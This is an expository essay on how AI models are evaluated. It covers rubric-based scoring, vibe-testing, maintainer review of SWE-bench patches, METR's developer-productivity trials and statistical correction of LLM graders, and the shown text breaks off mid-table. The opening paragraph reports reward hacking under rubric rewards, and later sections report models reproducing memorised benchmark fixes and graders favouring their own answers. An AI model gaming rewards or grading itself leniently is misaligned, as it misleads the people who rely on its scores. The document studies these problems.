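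The gaps in a rubric matter more when developers train a model on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with rubric scores as the reward. Strong model judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Running a holistic comparison alongside the rubric would reveal this kind of change.

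### How people test models for themselves

Many people choose a model by trying a few tasks of their own and seeing which answers they like, rather than relying on published rubrics or professional graders. This is known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all with technical backgrounds. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The criteria they chose most often were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their way of working (41%). The respondents were enthusiasts, so the survey doesn't show how common vibe-testing is among other users.

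Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, news sites, Reddit and YouTube. In one, a reviewer asked for an explanation for a non-technical audience in terms of cooking, and praised an answer for being clear and familiar. From these comparisons, they define vibe-testing as people adapting both what they test and how they judge the answers. People make choices such as the type of task, its context and how much to leave unsaid, and they judge the answers on qualities such as clarity, tone and mental effort.

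Adding one user's preferences to the scoring of a standard benchmark does not meet the definition, because it personalises only the judging and leaves the questions the same for everyone.

### A test built around one user

Itzhak and colleagues automated both parts for short Python exercises. A language model turns a description of a user into a profile, and another step rewrites each exercise as that user might phrase it. Two models then answer the rewritten exercise, and model judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on seven qualities. If only one program passes the exercise's tests, it wins. Otherwise, the judges' preferences decide, with each quality weighted from 1 to 5.

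Suppose both programs pass. Answer A is clearer and sounds more human, while answer B fits better into existing work and reflects the context more closely. The other qualities are tied. The simulated beginner gives these four qualities weights of 5, 5, 2 and 4, so A wins by 10 to 6 if the weights are added. The advanced developer gives them weights of 3, 1, 5 and 4, so B wins by 9 to 4.

The following figures are the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, on 100 exercises. The neutral rewrites changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

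| Simulated user | Original prompt | Personalised prompt | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

GPT-5.1 tended to answer the original exercises with concise code, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations like a tutor's. The judges considered the explanations better for a beginner, although the original prompt didn't mention beginners. GPT-5.1 gave that kind of help when the prompt included a request for it. The 3% therefore measures how well the model's default style suits a beginner, and the 77% measures how well it adapts on request. A beginner who types bare questions will have an experience closer to the 3% result.

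The effect also varied between models. For the beginner, personalised prompts raised Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against the small Gemma 3 4B from 48% to 93%, but left one Qwen model's win rate against another at 54%.

### How well the result holds up

Longer prompts alone do not explain the change. When Itzhak and colleagues added only one to three words, such as "simple" before "function", GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner rose from 3% to 16%. Weighting the seven qualities equally made little difference, giving 73% instead of 77%.

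Their check on the effect of correctness is less convincing. They report that ignoring correctness hardly affects the results, but the published figures are identical in every cell whether or not correctness is counted. That is surprising for Gemini and Gemma, since at least one of them failed 18% of the original exercises. The check may not have worked as intended.

The choice of model for rewriting the exercises matters more. When Qwen3-32B rewrote them and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, GPT-5.1 won only 40% of the beginner's comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues suspect that the change of judges caused the drop, but their other results suggest that most of it came from the new rewrites. On the first set of rewrites, GPT-5.1's win rate averaged 77% across three judges and was 72% with the only judge that was not also a contestant. Even if GPT-5.1 voted for itself every time, GPT-OSS-20B must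 have given it at least 59% to produce that average, so the win rate without GPT-5.1's own votes would still have been about 65% or more. For the advanced developer, however, counting only the independent judge's votes lowered GPT-5.1's win rate from 58% to 40%, which reversed the winner.

People confirmed only part of the judging. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers on behalf of the simulated beginner and advanced developer.

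| Agreement on the better answer | Original prompts | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 94% | 40% |
| Between students and model judges | 89% | 50% |

The study had only 32 pairs of answers, eight of them from personalised prompts, and it excluded pairs on which the model judges disagreed too much. The students found the long answers tiring, and some skimmed them. Itzhak and colleagues call the results for personalised prompts inconclusive. The students did not compare GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, so no person has confirmed the rise from 3% to 77%. The neutral rewrites are good evidence that personalised prompts change the model judges' preferences, but it is unknown whether real beginners would agree.

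The exercises also limit the findings. Both programs passed the tests in 94% of the original comparisons between these two models, so the judges were mostly choosing between correct answers. Personal preferences may matter less in longer projects, where a model that fails to finish the work is of little use however clear its explanations are.

### Criteria that hold for everyone and criteria that vary

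If physicians disagree about whether a reply directs the user to emergency help, the criterion may be unclear or one of them may have misread the reply. But a beginner and an advanced developer who prefer different answers can both be right, so an average over users can mislead. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate averages 26% across the four simulated users, but that figure doesn't reflect the rate for any one of them.

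A personal criterion is reliable if the same user makes the same choice again. Its validity is easier to check than that of a criterion for health advice, because testers can see which model the user goes on to use. Itzhak and colleagues checked neither, since their users were simulated. They did build two profiles from real people's public posts and videos. The profile of a beginner on Reddit produced a similar rise, from 4% to 68% on 25 exercises, but the beginner did not judge any of the answers.

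Professional consensus suits some criteria in a health rubric better than others. Physicians are the right people to decide whether a bleeding patient needs emergency help. HealthBench also has them judge communication, including whether a reply suits a layperson, but laypeople can better report whether they understood it. A test could take its medical criteria from physicians and its clarity criteria from patients, and require a minimum score on the medical ones.

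## Code that passes its tests and the maintainers who review it

Open-source software projects already combine a minimum standard with human judgement. A code change normally has to pass the project's automatic tests and then satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. Coding benchmarks usually include the tests but not the maintainer's review.

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified starts from a bug report that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. One report concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames ending in a line break. Programmers fixed this by replacing `$` with `\Z` in the pattern that usernames have to match, because `$` also allows a final line break. The model being tested receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

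An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passes both before and after the original repair, so it can detect a change that breaks something else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review changes that had passed the tests, to find out how many a project would want. It recruited four maintainers by e-mail, two from scikit-learn (machine learning software), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). Their projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. Four models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI had each attempted the problems once, and the maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting changes, of which 265 had passed the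 tests. METR used the 31 that had failed only to check whether the tests reject good work.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each bug. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress it made towards an acceptable solution. METR did not tell them who had written each change. Unlike in their normal work, they could not run the project's automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests because the models' instructions had not asked for proper ones.

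The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, without knowing which changes those were. Their projects had already accepted all 47 as the actual fixes for bugs in the same set, but this time the maintainers accepted only 68%.

### Dividing by the human baseline

If maintainers turn away a third of the work that their own projects once accepted, a low acceptance rate for AI may partly reflect how they review. METR therefore divides each model's rate by the rate for people:

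adjusted score = share of AI changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

A model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. This means they accept its work half as often as human work, not that they would accept half of it. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Changes that failed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, and their unadjusted scores were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply the averages themselves. The adjustment divides the share that maintainers accepted, *m*, by 0.68, which adds about 0.47*m*. This increase must equal the 10.7-point difference between the gaps, so *m* is about 23%, the adjusted average is about 33% and the average test score is about 58%.

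METR's margin of error for the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline itself. With 47 human changes, the standard error of the 68% is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.068

and the true rate could lie anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The model with 34% could then have an adjusted score as low as 0.34 / 0.81 ≈ 42% or as high as 0.34 / 0.55 ≈ 62%. The average gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 30 points for this reason alone. It would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%, so the existence of a gap is well supported, but its size is much less certain. METR asked for reviews of only half the human changes to save time. Reviews of all 95 would have narrowed the range for the baseline to roughly 59% to 77%.

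Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers' inconsistency affects human and AI changes alike, and that it only ever leads them to reject good work. Suppose that a share *g* of a model's changes deserve to be accepted, and that maintainers accept 68% of the deserving changes and none of the others. They accept 0.68*g* in total, and dividing by 0.68 recovers *g*. But inconsistent reviewers probably let some bad work through as well. If they accept 10% of the undeserving changes, then

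0.34 = 0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*)

and *g* is about 41%, not 50%.

The maintainers may also have guessed who wrote some of the changes. The human-written changes were already in their projects, so a maintainer who recognised one might have accepted it more readily, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. AI code also has recognisable patterns, and the code reviewers in the survey described earlier were less willing to accept a change they knew came from an AI. METR adds that the comparison was unequal because people usually revise their code in response to a reviewer's comments, while each model had one attempt and no feedback.

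The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them and never reviewed the same one, so the 68% is not a measure of reliability in the usual sense, and nobody can calculate a kappa. Some of the rejections may come from disagreement between individuals, and others may come from project standards that have changed since the original repair. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes at about 90% of the way to an acceptable solution, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. When METR lowered the threshold to count any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

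### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes did not properly fix the bug, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the third reason could be a matter of taste, because the first two are functional failures that the tests should have caught.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its change did not really fix the bug. They accepted Claude Opus 4's work barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this area than the Anthropic models.

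METR also converted the results into time horizons. Its usual method, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
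|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second according to the tests but ties for last according to the maintainers, so the choice of judge may affect how models rank as well as how high they score. But each model's time horizon is a rough estimate, because SWE-bench gives the human time for each problem only as a range, such as 15 minutes to an hour, which METR counts as 30 minutes. Few problems are very short or very long, so METR also had to extend the curves beyond most of the data.

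A sixfold drop from 50 minutes to 8 may also sound worse than it is. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose at a nearly steady rate. If the same is true of these bug reports, longer tasks are barely harder over most of the range from 8 to 50 minutes.

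METR reports weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and it shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

All three projects showed a gap between test results and maintainers' decisions, of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's. METR notes that it studied only part of one benchmark and ran the models in only one way, and that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rates do not apply to the models of late 2026.

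### Tests that reject valid work

METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, which is safe only if the tests rarely fail good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 problems and found valid work on only one problem. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined.

OpenAI divides the flaws into two main types. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct solution need not share, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, they checked for things not specified in the description. In one such problem, SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, missed a solution to certain equations about remainders. The original programmer had fixed three related bugs in a single change, and the tests cover all three, but the description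 given to the model covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, by looking among the problems most likely to be faulty. METR's one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. A flawed test can also fail a change that was wrong anyway. OpenAI would count that as a flaw in the problem, but METR would not count it as a mistake. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of all the failed changes, the average gap between tests and maintainers would fall from 24 points to about 12. METR's correction, which uses the observed rate of 3.7%, barely changes the gap.

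Faulty tests can also raise a score if a model has memorized the original fix. OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of the Django username problem, and the model reproduced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that setting and the version of Django that introduced it. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

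SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, has a similar problem. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, yet OpenAI estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score only about 70%, so by that estimate at least ten points of the top score come from broken tasks. Human reviewers judged tests that check too little to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. A maintainer who reads the code may notice a missing feature even if the tests do not check for it.

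### The comparison on 18 tasks

In METR's earlier comparison, from August 2025, the original human changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. None of the 15 submissions that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. METR reports how often each of five faults occurred.

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
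| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests tended to have working code, but passing did little to predict whether they had the other four faults. All four passing submissions had inadequate tests of their own. METR told the maintainers in the later study to overlook this fault, so they would probably have accepted even fewer changes under their normal rules.

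The two studies do not conflict, because four submissions are very few. In March 2026, maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests. At that rate, all four submissions would fail review by chance about one time in seven.

METR's staff also estimated how long a person would need to repair each submission. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The maintainers had originally taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks themselves. METR calls its repair estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code, so the estimates are only weak evidence that the agent saves developers time when its code is not ready. The 18 tasks came from a trial in which METR measured how long the work took and got a different result.

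### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, describes the trial. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

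The researchers randomised tasks rather than people, so each developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
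| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the measured effect corresponds to 119 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the trial only narrowly rules out no effect, but it much more firmly rules out the 20% saving that the developers believed in.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Perhaps the work felt easier and they mistook this for speed, but the trial did not test that explanation. METR later wrote that the difference between test results and maintainers' verdicts makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who receives code that works but does not meet the project's standards still has to repair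 it.

The developers were wrong about something a clock can measure, so the measurement should be believed over their impressions. People's impressions of their own productivity are therefore no substitute for timing them. The developers' error is no reason to overrule a maintainer who calls a piece of code hard to maintain, because no comparable instrument measures that. The programmers who approved an assistant's wrong answers about medical software made a similar mistake, but they lacked expert knowledge rather than a timed measurement.

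The slowdown applies to a narrow group of developers. They knew their large, mature projects very well, which leaves an assistant less to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before.

### What happened when METR repeated the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and reported on it in February 2026. This time, AI appeared to save time. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

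Some developers refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose AI would save a developer three hours on one task and ten minutes on another. If the developer submits only the second, the measured benefit will be small, even if the timing is accurate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are poor evidence of how much more.

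Time measurements had also become harder to interpret. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, which makes it unclear how many minutes belong to each. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* mentions analysing transcripts of coding agents automatically as one alternative.

A newer pilot avoids some of these difficulties by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

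Participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without it. The outcome is the program's running time, an objective measure that does not depend on how fast anyone felt. But because every participant had AI, the pilot only compares one model with another and does not show how much faster either makes people than they would be on their own. It also involves only one task, whose outcome is very easy to measure.

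### Capabilities in November 2026

The models in METR's 2025 trials and reviews are now far behind the best. In METR's November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues find that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the 18-task comparison, had a time horizon of about an hour. According to Newsroom America, horizons on METR's original plot doubled about every four months, and the updated plot, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, shows some capabilities still improving exponentially.

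The clearest gains are on tasks whose results METR can check automatically, so these gains do not replace a new review by maintainers. The 2025 gap may have narrowed, since models improved at code quality even during the period METR studied. Applying the old ratio to the new horizons would not give the present gap, because the tasks are different and METR could not establish how the gap was changing.

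For work without a checkable answer, METR used people as judges or as the standard of comparison. Its researchers scored the evaluations that models had designed, as the opening section described. They are well placed to assess usefulness because they design evaluations themselves. METR could also check their scores by recording whether anyone later uses a design after some changes. Without this record, a low score for a first draft might be as ambiguous as a maintainer's rejection, which can mean that the work is useless or that it needs another 20 minutes.

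In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse at it than people, according to Newsroom America. Testers need some standard for how good the arguments are before they can say who scores them better. If that standard is other people's scores, it will work while models are clearly worse than people. After that, a disagreement with the human ratings will no longer show who is mistaken, a difficulty that the organisers of the translation tests also met. Overall, METR found models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

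## Correcting an automatic grader with a small sample of human ratings

People judge slowly, and the maintainers in METR's study reviewed only 296 code changes. Language models grade far more cheaply. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared ways of reducing bias in model graders. The set-up that agreed best with people cost about $0.001 per verdict, or $10 for 10,000 answers, but it agreed with them only 71% of the time. A grader's errors may also all push the score in the same direction.

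A statistical method reduces this problem by having a language model grade every answer and people rate a random sample. Testers then use the average difference between the human and model scores on the sample to correct the model's average for all the answers.

### What sways a model grader

A model grader can compare two answers or score one at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems (ten systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950). Single scores avoid this growth, but they may miss small differences between answers and may shift when testers change the grader.

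An automatic grader's choice between two answers can depend on their order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, showing each pair in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed their preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article.

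Soumik, however, found that the order of the answers had almost no effect in five models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that language models from 2026 hardly react to order either. The type of comparison may explain part of the difference. Soumik used identical answers and allowed ties, whereas Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between very similar summaries. Zarei and colleagues suspect that graders choose by position when they cannot tell the two apart. Allowing ties and asking graders to assess each criterion reduced the inconsistency by 44–65%.

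Showing each pair in both orders also helps identify unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference answer 47–51% of the time, no better than guessing, while verdicts that stayed the same matched it 60–69% of the time.

Length is harder to assess because, as in Arena's votes, longer answers may also be better. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons at first, and 57% once every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article. Soumik used pairs that should have tied, in which one answer was a padded or formatted version of the other. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other.

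| Grader | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every automatic grader except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

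Graders may also favour their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies confused this bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. If such a grader wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures, it would wrongly pass more than 15% of its own. On HealthBench, the bias changed models' scores by up to ten points.

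*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored as equally good, and found that more capable graders were often no less biased toward their own answers. But Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, so the bias seems to depend on the model and the task.

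Typed decision models, a newer kind of grader, return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues found them 37 times cheaper than language models from 2026, but also more biased. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone reduced a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Testers can reduce some of these biases by changing the prompt or controlling length, but they are unlikely to anticipate every bias. The statistical correction does not require testers to know which biases a grader has.

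### The correction, step by step

The corrected score is

estimate = mean automatic score on all answers + mean of (human score − automatic score) on the rated answers

Suppose a grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People rate a random 200 of these and pass 65%, while the grader passes 79% of the same 200. The estimate is

0.80 + (0.65 − 0.79) = 0.66

The same sum can be written as 0.65 + (0.80 − 0.79), which is the human pass rate plus one percentage point. The extra point is there because the grader's results suggest that the sample was slightly harder than the full set. Most of the information still comes from the 200 human ratings.

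The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and the raters disagree about individual answers.

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 124 | 34 |
| **Grader fails** | 6 | 36 |

The grader wrongly passes 17% of the sample and wrongly fails 3%. Without the grader, the standard error of the human pass rate is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.034

With the correction, the main source of error is the difference between the two scores, which is −1 for 17% of answers, +1 for 3% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.14² ≈ 0.18, so the standard error is

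√(0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.030

Grading 10,000 answers automatically has reduced the error only from 3.4 points to 3.0. Testers can do a little better by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (automatic mean on all answers − automatic mean on the rated answers)

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings. The best weight is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the automatic score, about 0.64 here. It lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. Without the grader, matching that would take about 283 human ratings, 83 more than with it. Even with unlimited automatically graded answers, the grader would save only 86 ratings. A grader that agrees with people 80% of the time therefore saves less than a third of the human ratings.

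A more accurate grader reduces the number of human ratings needed by much more. If it wrongly passed only 4% of answers and wrongly failed 1%, 200 human ratings combined with the grader would give an estimate as precise as nearly 900 human ratings alone.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead estimates the grader's two error rates separately. In the example, the grader passes 95.4% of the answers that people pass and 48.6% of those that people fail. If the true pass rate is θ, the grader's pass rate should be 0.954θ + 0.486(1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.80 gives θ ≈ 0.67, close to the first result.

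### From summaries to chatbot votes

The method adapts control variates, a standard technique for reducing error in simulations. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied it to computer-written summaries and answers to search questions in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018). They collected about 10,000 human judgements and combined them with BLEU and similar metrics. This reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7–13%, although they proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a smaller error.

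One cause was that the metrics predicted human ratings of individual answers poorly. For one question-answering system, the correlation was only 0.31, even though the same metric ranked whole systems well. The correction depends on how well a metric predicts ratings of individual answers, and many translation metrics are also worse at scoring individual outputs than at ranking systems.

The other cause was inconsistency among the raters. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human opinion, and γ is the variance due to raters divided by the variance in actual quality, each rating becomes more valuable by a factor of

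(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.0, so even a metric that perfectly predicted the average opinion would only double the value of a rating: (1 + 1) / (1 − 1 + 1) = 2. When raters corrected the summaries instead of scoring them, γ fell to 0.36, which raises the maximum gain from a factor of 2 to 3.8. But a corrected summary cost about $0.40 and a scored one $0.15, and the number of corrections a summary needs is not quite the same as its overall quality.

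*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general framework that also covers quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions, and accurate predictions make them narrower.

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, used this framework to evaluate AI models. In one test, they took 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 language models. They gave the method only a few of these votes, along with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on all the comparisons, and checked how well it recovered the Bradley-Terry scores. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts was as useful as having 20–25% more human votes, and the range across all the graders they tried was 20–35%. With a very poor grader, the best weight for its verdicts falls towards zero and the result approaches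 the one from human votes alone.

### A limit when the grader is no better than the model

Uncorrected grades can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A correctly answers those 80 and 5 others, while model B correctly answers the same 80 and 15 others. On the 20 questions the grader gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. Model A therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95 and model B scores 80 + 5 = 85, although B is the better model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the grader does and more.

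The correction removes this bias on average, but testers need human ratings for every model, because a grader may be lenient towards one and strict towards another. If two models each have a standard error of 2.8 points from separate samples, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4 points. That is too large to distinguish leading models that are two or three points apart.

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on how many human ratings the grader can save. If the grader agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model being tested passes, no unbiased method can cut the number of ratings needed for a given precision by more than half. The proof assumes that both people and the grader give pass-or-fail scores and that testers randomly choose which answers people rate.

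The limit arises because strong models rarely fail. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, of which 950 pass. Each grader in this table disagrees with people on 50 of those answers, which is an agreement rate of 95%.

| Real failures caught (of 50) | Good answers wrongly failed | Most that one rating can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Even in the best case, half the answers that the grader fails are good. The grader in the last row passes every answer, whatever it says, so it saves no human ratings. The grader in the middle row saves fewer ratings than the one in the earlier example, which agreed with people only 80% of the time but judged a model that failed far more often. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many ratings a grader will save.

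Dorner and colleagues used real data to estimate the largest factor by which an automatic grader could reduce the number of human ratings needed. On MMLU, this factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test with open-ended questions, the factor came close to two for some models when GPT-4 was the grader, but never reached it.

The limit is less strict if grading is easier than the task. When the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is four. A rubric may help because checking whether a reply mentions a symptom is easier than knowing that it should. Replacing yes-or-no grades with probabilities also helped in the experiments, but the gain stayed below two when the grader was weaker than the model. More careful sampling may help too, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely raised the gain above the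 limit for the strongest models.

### Whether a model may replace a human rater

The correction requires human ratings in every evaluation. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead test whether a model could replace a human rater. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have rated.

1. Leave out one person, and compare that person's rating of each item, and the model's, with the ratings from everyone else.
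2. Calculate how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly above the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
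4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer to the others on 12 of 100 items, the person is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.82 and the person's is 0.88. Although the person was closer more often, the model wins when ε is 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006), but not when ε is 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23). Passing can therefore mean only that the model is not much worse than a person, and ε determines how much worse it may be.

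Calderon and colleagues tried six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral on ten datasets. The table gives results for six of the datasets, using prompts without worked examples. Only four of the models could process images.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
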